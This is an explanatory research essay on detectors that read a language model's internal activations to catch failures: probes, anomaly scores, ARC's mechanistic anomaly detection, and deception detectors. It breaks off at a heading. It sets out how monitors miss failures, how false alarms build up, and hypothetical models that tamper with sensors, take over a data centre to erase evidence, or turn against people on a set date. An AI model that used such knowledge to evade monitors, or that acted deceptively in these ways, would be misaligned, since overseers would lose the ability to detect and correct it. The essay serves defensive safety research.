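# Can detectors that read a model's internal state catch failures produced the same way as successes?

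## Detectors that read a model's internal state, and what they assume

An internal detector flags an AI system's outputs by examining the numbers the system computes while producing them. The various kinds all address the same problem, which is that bad outputs often look fine. A wrong date reads as smoothly as a right one, and a good lie looks like the truth. A detector has something to find if failures leave a trace in those numbers that successes don't, but even a very good detector may have nothing to find if the same computation produces both.

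A language model may learn from its training text to link Barack Obama with Chicago. It then correctly completes "Barack Obama taught law in the city of" with "Chicago". But given a sentence about Obama's birthplace, it may follow the same link and output "Chicago" again, when the right answer is Honolulu. Researchers call plausible but false outputs like this hallucinations. The example is adapted from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which mistakenly says Obama studied in Chicago. He taught there but took his degrees in New York and Massachusetts.

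### What there is to read

A language model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers that runs to a few thousand entries even in small models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write one layer's work as

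h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ. Attention (Attn) adds information from other tokens, which gives h′. The MLP is a small network that transforms each token's vector separately and often adds stored facts. Every layer reads from and adds to the same running total, which researchers call the residual stream. The numbers in it are the model's activations, or hidden states. The final vector at the last token determines a probability for every possible next token.

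The builder of a detector picks a layer and a position, often a middle layer and the last token, and records the vector h there. The mechanism, the causal steps from input to output, runs through many layers and positions, so h may contain little information about it.

### Probes, anomaly scores and uncertainty estimates

The commonest internal detector is the linear probe. Its designer collects labelled examples, say a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones, runs them through the model and saves h for each. A standard fitting procedure then finds a vector of weights w and a constant b such that the score

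s = w·h + b

comes out high for the false statements and low for the true ones. On a new output the probe computes s and raises an alarm if s exceeds a chosen threshold. In geometric terms w is a direction, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe work on probes that Google DeepMind has since put into user-facing versions of its Gemini model to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest probe averages w·h over every token of the prompt. Probes cost very little to run, because the model computes the activations anyway.

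A probe needs a difference that points in the same direction across cases, but that difference can be ordinary. A probe can separate French sentences from English ones even though neither language is unusual for the model. Similarly, the harmful requests that Kramár and colleagues wanted to catch look a lot like the everyday questions of people who defend networks.

An anomaly score does without examples of failure, which is its great attraction when nobody has yet seen the failure in question. The designer assembles a trusted set, examples on which the model is known to behave well, and computes the mean μ of their activations and the covariance matrix Σ, a record of how widely the activations spread in each direction. The usual score for a new activation is its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted mean:

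D(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each departure by the normal spread in its direction. Suppose activations had two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 1 and 10 in the trusted set. A departure of 5 along the first coordinate gives a distance of 5, which is worth investigating, while the same departure along the second gives a distance of 0.5, which is routine.

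Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried this score and many others in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They state the assumption as a hypothesis that anomalous examples produce statistical outliers inside the network. *Trust The Typical* (2026) relies on a similar assumption about harmful prompts and outputs. Its detector models only safe text and flags whatever falls outside it. Such detectors also need most harmless outputs to stay close to the trusted set, but some, such as a good poem in Welsh, may not.

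Uncertainty estimates start from the model's output probabilities. The simplest is the probability p of the answer given. Another is the entropy of the whole distribution over possible answers,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

which is 2 bits when four answers get 25% each and about 0.24 bits when one gets 97% and the other three get 1% each. A designer can also draw several answers to the same question and measure how far they disagree in meaning. All of these methods assume, as Cheang and colleagues put it for confidence-based detectors in general, that lower confidence goes with a higher chance of error. They do not assume that low confidence is rare. A model that faces a long quiz on obscure people may be unsure most of the time, and its entropy could still sort the guesses from the knowledge.

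So only the anomaly score depends on failures having unusual internal states. An argument that those states look normal is a strong objection to anomaly scores but, on its own, a much weaker one to probes.

### Unusual, different, readable

Discussions of internal detectors tend to conflate three claims about a failure: that its internal state is unusual, that a different mechanism produced it, and that it leaves a mark some detector can read. One of these claims can easily be true when another is false.

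A model that guesses because it lacks a fact works differently from one that recalls the fact, but guessing can be the most common thing the model does. In one of the two models that Cheang and colleagues examined, wrong guesses outnumbered right answers by two to one, and probes still identified the wrong guesses well. Conversely, a model's internal state could be unusual even when it uses its usual mechanism and answers correctly. For example, a model might add nine-digit numbers by the same steps as three-digit ones, yet its activations on the long sums could lie far outside a trusted set of short sums.

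The Obama sentences show that a probe can distinguish two cases even when the model produces both answers by the same mechanism. One prompt contains "taught" and the other "born", and the activations carry that difference whatever the model does next. If most of the birthplace answers in a probe's training set are false, the probe can score well by detecting "born". It will then flag every birthplace answer, including the correct answer, Honolulu.

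Even a signal that accurately marks an error may not be part of what caused it. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold leftover information that no later layer uses. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports a direct test in which experimenters pushed the activations of seven models along the direction that a probe had learned for hallucinations, to see whether the answers would become correct. The correction rate was 0% in all seven. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that the probe was reading a symptom of the error. A model may carry the same information by another route, in which case interfering with one copy would change nothing. Barez and colleagues make this point about a related test, which deletes the information a probe reads.

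A detector can rely on a symptom of lying, even one that lying doesn't require. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare this to interrogation, which works, to the extent that it does, because people are more likely to feel stress when they lie, although they can lie without it. They add that unless something consistent happens inside the model whenever it lies, there is no reason to expect a detector to work beyond its training examples.

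A detector's chance of finding a consistent mark depends on the kind of falsehood. In a sincere error, nothing in the model contradicts the false output. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that is wrong about an event after its training cutoff, and they would not expect a detector to notice the error. In a knowing falsehood, the model represents X as true but outputs not-X, and a detector might find that contradiction.

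Sorting real outputs into these two kinds is harder than defining them. If developers train a model to answer wrongly whenever a trigger phrase appears, the model may still represent the right answer, or it may have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a system prompt that identified it as Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to talk Gemini out of the new identity. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed what the model took to be true. If so, "I am Qwen" was a sincere error, and a lie detector that didn't flag it was working correctly.

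Their extreme case of a shared mechanism is a model that is only an enormous table of stored replies. Some of the replies are lies by any outside standard. The model looks up every reply in the same way, and presumably no pattern in the table's storage codes separates the lies from the rest, so a detector could catch the lies only if it already had the right answers.

### A ceiling, and a way around it

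There is an exact limit on what any detector can get out of a given set of activations. Let P be the distribution of activations over failures and Q the distribution over successes. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap in probability that the two assign to any one region A of the space of activations:

TV = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

It is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap at all. A detector with a fixed threshold amounts to a choice of region in which to raise the alarm. Its true-positive rate, the share of failures that it flags, is P(A). Its false-positive rate, the share of successes that it flags by mistake, is Q(A). The first can therefore exceed the second by at most TV, a bound that *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies to detectors of machine-written text. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares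 of failures and of successes classified correctly, so

balanced accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2 ≤ (1 + TV)/2

with TPR and FPR for the two rates. The best possible detector flags exactly those activations that are more probable under failure than under success, and it attains the bound. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, derives this form from a classical result, Le Cam's lemma. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) gives the lemma in its usual wording: the smallest achievable sum of the two error rates is 1 − TV. With a TV of 0.2, the best balanced accuracy is 0.6, and a detector that catches 70% of failures must also flag at least half of all successes.

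TV can be exactly zero. Sanderink studies software that ranks company shares. If the relation between a share's features and its later return changes while the distribution of the features stays the same, no summary of the software's own error estimates can detect the change better than chance. The same problem arises for a language model when facts change. Asking it who is president produces the same activations and the same answer the day after an inauguration as the day before, although the answer has become false.

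For a fixed set of questions, however, the ceiling is less informative than it seems, because the model computes its activations from the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that for almost all settings of a model's parameters, different prompts give different activations at the last token. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. If the model gives only one answer to each prompt, and whether that answer is right never changes, then no activation occurs among both the failures and the successes, so TV equals 1 and the ceiling is a perfect score. A detector could reach that score by recovering the question from the activations and looking up the right answer in a built-in list. It would be using the model's internal state only as a copy of the question.

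Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, states the general point as a proposition: once a detector has everything the model was given, the activations add no information, and an unrestricted detector does at least as well without them. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) had reached much the same conclusion about the vectors that language models compute for words in context, and argued that a formal account of how easily a property can be extracted was therefore needed. Activations can still help a simple detector, because the model may have turned something that is hard to work out from the text into something that a weighted sum can pick up.

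*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) gives a proof that no efficient probe can predict which inputs trigger a model's bad behaviour if a suitable cryptographic function selects them. The proof relies on activations being efficiently computable from inputs, which works only if one can compute them without the function's secret key. A model that acts on the trigger has to evaluate the function itself, so the result is somewhere in its activations, where a probe may be able to read it.

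A detector's success matters only if it carries over to new cases. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for one reason it might not. They gave words random labels, which a probe could get right only by learning the labels itself, and compared its accuracy on them with its accuracy on the real task. If a probe does well on both, its accuracy shows little about the model. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe separated true from false perfectly in a game about a secret bit, but the system prompt stated the bit, so the probe may have been reading a retained copy of the prompt. A change of format can also make probes less accurate. Kramár and colleagues found that probes they had trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

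### From a score to an alarm

Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. TV also limits AUROC, to at most ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is 0.68 when TV is 0.2.

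AUROC measures how well a detector ranks bad outputs above good ones, but a working monitor also needs a threshold for raising alarms. When failures are rare, the false-positive rate at that threshold largely determines what share of alarms are real. Suppose a model produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are bad, and a detector catches 70% of the bad outputs at a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 700 failures, misses 300, and raises 9,990 false alarms on the 999,000 good outputs, so about one alarm in fifteen is real. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.07%.

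A monitor with a high AUROC can still fail at the threshold where it is used. Gao tested monitors that predict whether a language-model agent will carry out instructions planted in a tool result it has just read. One monitor reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions on at least one of ten attempts. The test was small, with slightly fewer than the 40 such cases Gao had set as a minimum beforehand, but chance is unlikely to explain missing all 38. Other monitors, with thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate, had actual rates of 18.7% and 20%. False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks the same task repeatedly. With ten independent checks of a harmless task, a 5% false-alarm rate per check gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

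Updating a model can also make a probe's threshold outdated. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that harmless updates to a model shift the false-positive rate of a probe fitted to the old version, while the AUROC changes little. In the example above, an increase in the false-positive rate from 1% to 2% would add 9,990 false alarms, and someone who watched only the AUROC could easily miss the change.

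## Primes and Carmichael numbers: one test passed for two reasons

An anomaly score compares a model's activations with those in a trusted set. In 2022 Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, proposed comparing the reasons for the model's behaviour instead. In his proposal, called mechanistic anomaly detection, researchers explain why a model behaves well on a trusted set, then flag any new input on which that explanation no longer accounts for the good behaviour. This could catch a bad output that looks perfect, as long as the model reached it in a new way.

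### The diamond in the vault

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the proposal with a diamond in a vault. Several cameras watch the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to use these predictions to choose a plan that keeps the diamond safe. But the model predicts only images, and the images can look good for two reasons: the diamond stayed where it was, or someone stole it and tampered with the cameras. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out about the world.)

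The owner first collects cases in which the diamond appeared to stay put and really did. In these cases, the model predicts that views from different angles will agree and that the diamond will look the same from one frame to the next. The owner then explains, from the model's weights and inputs, why its computation produces this very specific pattern. If the model simulates physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. When the model predicts a safe-looking diamond on a new input, the owner checks whether the same explanation also accounts for that prediction.

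Two video frames of the diamond usually match because its atoms stayed in place. If a thief swaps it for a fake between the frames, they still match, but only because the thief made a good copy.

The nine-digit sums from the previous section show how this differs from measuring unusual activations. They might get high anomaly scores, but they shouldn't set off a mechanistic detector, because the model adds them by its usual steps. Mark Xu, who worked on the proposal with Christiano, made the same point about large numbers in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP.

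They also discussed a model that checks the date before every decision and plans to turn against people on day 50. If training covers only the first 40 days, any explanation of the model's good behaviour has to include that this check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, and the detector can raise an alarm even if nobody can tell what the model is about to do. An ordinary anomaly score might also catch this if the result of the check had its own direction in the activations, because any change along a direction that never varied in the trusted set would be abnormal.

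A trusted set may contain a little tampering that nobody noticed, so a full explanation of the set would include tampering. ARC deals with this conservatively, by flagging a new input if any set of reasons that could be the complete set of good ones fails to explain it. Suppose the diamond looked safe because nobody tried to steal it (90% of cases), because the lock held (9.3%), because a guard stepped in (0.4%) or because of tampering (0.3%). The owner doesn't know which reasons are bad, but is confident that bad ones account for at most 0.5% of cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99.5% of cases could therefore be the complete set of good ones. The detector flags tampering, because the other three reasons cover 99.7%, but it also wrongly flags the guard, because the reasons other than the guard cover 99.6%. If a cleaner trusted set let the owner lower the limit from 0.5% to 0.35%,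 the detector would still flag tampering but would no longer flag the guard.

### Why 561 passes

All this depends on telling one reason from another with a reasonable amount of computation. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers whether that is always possible, and takes its hardest case from number theory.

The Fermat test is a quick check for whether a number n is prime. It picks a random number a below n, computes aⁿ and accepts n if

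aⁿ = a (mod n)

which means that aⁿ and a leave the same remainder on division by n. Computers can do this quickly even when n has hundreds of digits, because repeated squaring reaches large powers in few steps. Every prime passes, by a theorem of Fermat's, and most composite numbers soon fail. For n = 15 and a = 2, for example, the remainder is 8 rather than 2, so 15 is not prime.

But 561 = 3·11·17 passes for every a. Fermat's theorem also implies that a^(p−1) = 1 (mod p) whenever p is a prime that does not divide a. For the three prime factors of 561, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, and all of these divide 560:

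560 = 2·280 = 10·56 = 16·35

So if one of the three primes does not divide a, then a⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by that prime, and multiplying by a gives a⁵⁶¹ ≡ a modulo the prime. If the prime does divide a, both sides are 0 modulo the prime. The difference a⁵⁶¹ − a is therefore divisible by 3, 11 and 17, and so by their product, 561.

Carmichael numbers are composite numbers that pass the Fermat test for every a. A number n passes for every a exactly when no prime divides n twice and p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime factor p. (ARC omits the first condition, without which 9 would qualify.) A prime meets these conditions trivially because its only prime factor is itself, while a Carmichael number meets them through a series of coincidences among its factors. One could argue that the shared condition is a single reason for passing, so this is not an example of two mechanisms. Nobody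 has a definition of "mechanism" precise enough to settle the matter.

Only 43 Carmichael numbers are below a million, compared with 78,498 primes, so anyone who tests numbers at random will hardly ever meet one. They become a danger when people use the test as their definition of a prime and have an AI system search for a number that passes and also has some other property. If that property is rare among primes but common among composites, the search may well return a Carmichael number. In an extreme case, a search for a multiple of 3 above 100 that passes for every a will return a Carmichael number such as 561, because no multiple of 3 above 100 is prime.

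In the vault example, the search looks for a plan that produces good images, and the additional property might be that the plan uses few resources. If real protection takes many resources and tampering takes few, the search could easily select tampering. The predictor might give no more indication of which kind of plan it had approved than the Fermat test gives of why 561 passed. ARC concedes that one might not call this a failure of alignment, since in some sense the system "doesn't know" what it is doing, but argues that the result could be just as catastrophic.

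### A better test

A modest change to the test exposes 561. If n is prime and x² = 1 (mod n), then n divides (x − 1)(x + 1), so it must divide one of the two factors. The only square roots of 1 are therefore 1 and −1, where −1 means the remainder n − 1. Composite numbers can have more, and 561 has eight. The Miller–Rabin test looks for the extra ones. It divides n − 1 by 2 until the result is odd, which for 560 gives 35, then raises a to that power and squares repeatedly. With a = 2, the remainders modulo 561 are

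2³⁵ → 263, 2⁷⁰ → 166, 2¹⁴⁰ → 67, 2²⁸⁰ → 1

Since 67² = 4,489 = 8·561 + 1, 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. It is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 cannot be prime. It also leads to factors of 561, because 66·68 is a multiple of 561, and 66 shares the factor 33 with 561 while 68 shares the factor 17. Only 10 of the 560 possible values of a fail to show that 561 is composite. For any odd composite number, at most a quarter of the possible values fail, so the chance that twenty random choices all fail is less than one in a trillion.

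The Fermat test may also compute 67, the number that shows 561 is composite. A computer that works through the binary digits of 561 from the left reaches 2⁵⁶¹ by way of 2³⁵, 2⁷⁰, 2¹⁴⁰ and 2²⁸⁰, so 67 appears among its intermediate values, much as a clue might appear among a network's activations. The test treats 67 like any other remainder. A detector that compared neighbouring values might learn from primes alone that squaring gives 1 only when the previous value was 1 or −1, but its designer would have to think of making that comparison. If the computer works from the right instead, 67 never comes up.

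The two reasons for passing are easy to tell apart only with the better test, and the Fermat test gives no obvious hint of how to find it. ARC also describes a second strong test, a randomised version of the AKS test, which replaces the number a with a polynomial. For a prime n, (a + X)ⁿ and a + Xⁿ have the same coefficients modulo n. Both strong tests resemble Fermat's, but nobody has an automatic procedure that turns the Fermat test into either of them. ARC notes that mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they found robust ones in the 1970s.

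In a comment collected in *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies*, Joe Benton separates two requirements that "distinguishing mechanisms" could refer to. The weaker one is that an efficient algorithm exists for identifying which mechanism a model used on a given input. The stronger one also requires a method for constructing that algorithm. Primality meets the weaker requirement, but nobody knows a general method that would have produced the better test. The stronger requirement matters more for a detector, because knowing that a suitable detector exists isn't enough to build it.

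One way to meet the stronger requirement would be to describe the better test very briefly in terms of the weaker one. ARC's example is an instruction to randomise particular parts of the Fermat test. If the instruction took fewer parameters than the Fermat test, a training process that had found the weak test could plausibly find the strong one too. Christiano thought such a description might exist, particularly for AKS, but did not have one.

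### The conjecture and the fallbacks

Christiano's preferred hope was that sufficiently distinct mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently. The limit on detectors from the previous section is no obstacle here, because whether a number is prime depends only on the number. The conjecture is about whether the mechanisms can be told apart in a reasonable time.

When ARC published the conjecture, Christiano knew of no function that can output 1 through two clearly distinct mechanisms and for which there is no known efficient way to tell which mechanism was responsible. He still put the chance that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering at only about 20%. A claim about all possible computations would have consequences across number theory and dynamical systems, so a few failed attempts to refute it are weak evidence that it is true. Counterexamples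 are also hard to look for because nobody has stated the conjecture precisely.

An example from ARC suggests that a hidden structure can affect a computation's output without being visible anywhere inside. In the example, a table of workers and jobs has a random number wherever a worker can do a job and zero elsewhere. If the table's determinant is nonzero, it is possible to give every worker a different job, but the calculation doesn't show who would do what. Similarly, the Fermat test shows that most composite numbers have factors without finding those factors.

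If no efficient method can recognise tampering, the problem extends beyond anomaly detection. Training a model to answer questions honestly would fail, because the model could not learn to give the right answers however strongly training rewarded them. Interpretability research, which tries to understand a network's computations, would face the same problem. ARC therefore considered other features of tampering that people might exploit.

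A straightforward option is to make the sensors so hard to fool that doing the real job is easier. Engineers could install many redundant sensors and use other AI systems to look for weaknesses. They would need only enough evidence to judge whether a particular set of recordings might result from tampering, rather than a sensor that recognises every attack, and they could reject anything suspicious. ARC worried that a predictor may treat a "sensor reading" as whatever ends up in a data centre's files, in which case an AI system that took over the data centre could erase all the evidence. ARC also worried that safety would depend on defenders always outmatching capable systems that would tamper if they could, which seems precarious.

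A less demanding option is to build sensors that nobody can fool by accident. The system that proposes plans would then have to aim at tampering to achieve it, and that aim might be detectable in the proposer even if the predictor didn't distinguish tampering from real success. But a proposer might also arrive at successful plans without making that distinction. ARC did not find an easy way to adapt the primality example to this setting, which is a slight reason for hope.

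ARC's remaining suggestion, which it describes as a vague catch-all, is to check that the model understands the situation. It would be strange if a capable model represented human faces as crudely as the Fermat test characterizes primes. Researchers could try to define knowledge formally, build detectors for tampering that the model knows about, and then test whether the model understands what is happening, for instance by monitoring how difficult certain questions are for it.

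### New reasons for good behaviour

Even a perfect detector of new reasons would have a serious drawback, because good behaviour can have new reasons too. ARC raised this problem from the start. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted cases and the model later foils a real theft, the diamond stays on camera for an unfamiliar reason, and the detector may treat the model's defence like tampering.

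ARC's proposed remedy uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the model foils a theft, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is safe, as they do when nobody attempts a theft. When a thief tampers with both, they agree because of the tampering. A detector could therefore check whether the agreement still comes from the usual common cause and ignore how the diamond was kept safe. ARC put this idea aside until it had a workable definition of explanation.

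In the AXRP interview, Xu offered a partial answer to the problem of false alarms. If new inputs come from the same distribution as a million trusted ones, a detector can flag everything it has never seen and still raise a false alarm only about once in a million inputs. But the world changes, so a model trained in 2023 will eventually receive inputs dated 2024, and a detector that flags any change in something that had been constant will flag those too. Xu hoped that "the same kind of reasoning" would cover such cases, so that a detector would not flag an AI journalist for reporting an attempted coup by its usual steps, but would flag it if it switched to making things up.

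Filan was sceptical, because an AI system in charge of the army facing that coup would have to think about problems it had never considered. Its reasoning might count as the same as before at some very general level, as a chess player's does when learning another board game, but at that level a model that has always been waiting for its chance to take over is also doing nothing new when it finally acts. Xu called this an extremely valid objection.

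David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, expects false alarms to be common, perhaps occurring whenever a thief brings a different type of drill. In the discussion of his critique, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a colleague still at ARC agreed that this was among the most worrying objections.

Matolcsi also describes a later idea of ARC's for separating tampering from novel defences, in which a detector could delete parts of a plan and check whether the predicted camera images become inconsistent. Half-finished tampering tends to leave the diamond on one camera and an empty vault on another. Half of an honest plan might lose the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. Matolcsi's counterexample is a thief who also attacks the cameras. If the model defends all of them, deleting half of its actions leaves some cameras exposed, and the detector flags an honest plan.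 According to Matolcsi, ARC had no solution to this.

Matolcsi also objected that some facts a model learns have no deeper explanation, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". If an explanation may take facts like that for granted, it is unclear why it may not also take for granted that the model behaves nicely when people ask it to, an assumption that could hide deception. Christiano, by then back at ARC, replied in 2026 that ARC's view had changed. It now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system, and to take for granted only facts about the data, preferring simple ones. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple fact, but the claim that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so no sensible learning method would adopt it as a basic assumption. This is a clearer answer than ARC had in 2025, but it makes the task much more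 ambitious. Matolcsi answered that they were no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

Checking whether an explanation still applies requires having one first, and ARC has concentrated on finding explanations. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would for the same amount of computing time. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and finding it by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ trials. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million trials in total. ARC expects the structure of real networks to be far more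 complicated. It doesn't require that people understand the explanations, which could be as large as the networks themselves.

By 2026 ARC had an algorithm that beats random sampling, on average over random weights, for simple networks called multilayer perceptrons. Progress on anomaly detection has been much slower. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account, Michael Winer of ARC lists it as an optional part of the organisation's plan that is "mostly on the back burner", and reports that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He could not say how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could, though many colleagues remain optimistic.

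Winer also gives a reason to doubt that studying a finished network will be enough. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, a method for telling its mechanisms apart might exist but be impossible to find from the weights. ARC therefore plans to watch networks during training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

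Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes two bets, that all computational phenomena have good explanations and that finding explanations for neural networks is not much harder than training the networks. He considers the first very likely to be true and the second less than 50% likely, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still endorses the intuition behind the diamond example, but acknowledges that ARC has done little to develop it recently, because the main difficulty is likely to be finding explanations at all.

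Other researchers have tried to detect mechanistic anomalies without waiting for a theory of explanation. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of its new methods based on how models process inputs did consistently better than simpler methods that use only activations.

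## Anomaly scores on image classifiers and on models trained to use a faulty rule

Much of the evidence on anomaly scores comes from image classifiers, networks that give every picture a label from a fixed list, even when the picture shows something that was never in the training data. For about a decade, researchers have looked for ways to flag such pictures, a task they call out-of-distribution detection. Most methods measure either how far a picture's activations lie from those of the training pictures, often by Mahalanobis distance, or how uncertain its label is.

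### Dogs that look like cats

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither measurement shows whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. A picture from a different source can produce typical activations, and the classifier can label it with high confidence.

In the paper's simplest example, a small network learned to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy and was then shown pictures of dogs. The dogs' activations overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had never required the network to represent the difference between dogs and cats, because cats were the only animals in the training set.

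Li and colleagues tested how common this problem is in four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each network, they fitted a linear classifier to activations from both familiar and foreign pictures, which gave it information a real detector would lack. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the harder foreign pictures from the familiar ones. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little strong, since they looked only for linear differences in the last hidden layer. The error falls slowly as networks get larger. One of the largest they tested, trained on internet-scale data, still had an error of more than 5%.

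Anomaly scores can also fail when the activations contain the difference. Mahalanobis distance counts departures in every direction, and most directions have nothing to do with what makes a picture foreign. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that worked best for a given set of foreign pictures, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the foreign pictures to choose those directions, and the best directions for one set made detection worse on others.

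An idealised case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose familiar activations have 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and foreign activations differ only by a shift of 6.4 in one direction. A probe for that direction would separate the two almost perfectly. But the squared Mahalanobis distance of a familiar activation is a sum of 4,096 squared deviations, with a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 90. The shift adds only 6.4² ≈ 41 to the mean, so the anomaly score has an AUROC of about 0.62.

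Uncertainty scores can also mislead, because a classifier can be unsure about a familiar picture and confident about a foreign one. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and Li and colleagues found that classifiers were less certain about these than about other familiar pictures. The classifiers were as confident about foreign photographs of striped textures as about familiar pictures. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted more than 60% of foreign ones on average.

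Anomaly scores do somewhat better on pictures that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong label. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, found that Mahalanobis distance detected these pictures with an AUROC of around 0.8 in an ordinary classifier. In a classifier designed to resist such attacks, the same score did no better than chance.

### Foreign inputs and wrong predictions

A detector that misses a foreign input does no harm if the model handles that input correctly. Users usually care whether the prediction is right, and a method that is good at finding foreign inputs may be poor at finding wrong predictions.

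Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, compared 16 methods on both tasks. They trained networks to diagnose skin lesions from photographs without rulers in them, and breast tumours from ultrasound images without written annotations. They then tested the networks on images that did contain rulers or annotations. For one network on the ultrasound images, the AUROCs were as follows:

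| Method | Finding annotated images | Finding wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Probability of the predicted class | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Mahalanobis distance was much better at finding the annotations but almost useless for finding the mistakes. With the same type of network, the pattern was weaker on the skin photographs, where the two methods scored 0.62 and 0.64 at finding mistakes.

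Anthony and Kamnitsas also edited the rulers and annotations out of 478 images to see how the predictions changed. Some diagnoses were correct only when the ruler or annotation was present. A marking can resemble a pattern that the network associates with a disease, which makes the network more confident in a diagnosis unrelated to the patient. A filter based on confidence keeps such predictions, and it scores higher for keeping the correct ones on a test that counts only correct answers. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both kinds of filter. In their tests, the remaining predictions were more accurate and less affected by markings, but the combination also discarded more predictions.

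### Training a model to follow two rules

To study language models that are right or wrong for different reasons, researchers need to know which reason applies to each answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) controlled this by fine-tuning models to answer yes-or-no questions correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice, and by a specific faulty rule when it contained Bob. They made 96 of these "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight base models and twelve tasks.

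Bob's rules are plausible mistakes rather than random ones. To decide whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, Bob checks whether it lies east of Greenwich. To decide whether a review is positive, he checks whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words. In arithmetic, he adds one to the first digit of the true result, so he accepts 12 + 14 = 36 and rejects 12 + 14 = 26. He also correctly rejects 12 + 14 = 27.

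Mallen and colleagues fitted an anomaly detector to easy questions with Alice's name, then tested whether it could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's. The change in difficulty imitates a situation where people can check a model's work only on easy problems. The detector used probes at every layer, each trained on Alice's easy questions, and measured the Mahalanobis distance of the probes' combined outputs. The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95.

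That figure probably overstates how well the method would work elsewhere. Every trusted prompt contained "Alice", so a detector could succeed just by flagging prompts without that name. EleutherAI therefore made the test harder in 2024, and Johnston and colleagues reported the full experiment in 2025. They used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names, and fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 32. The trusted set contained questions from the easiest quarter, with only four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained new questions from the hardest quarter, with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve of the Bob-like names. A name missing from the trusted set no longer indicated Bob's rule, because the Alice-like names in the test set were missing from it too.

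### Features and scores

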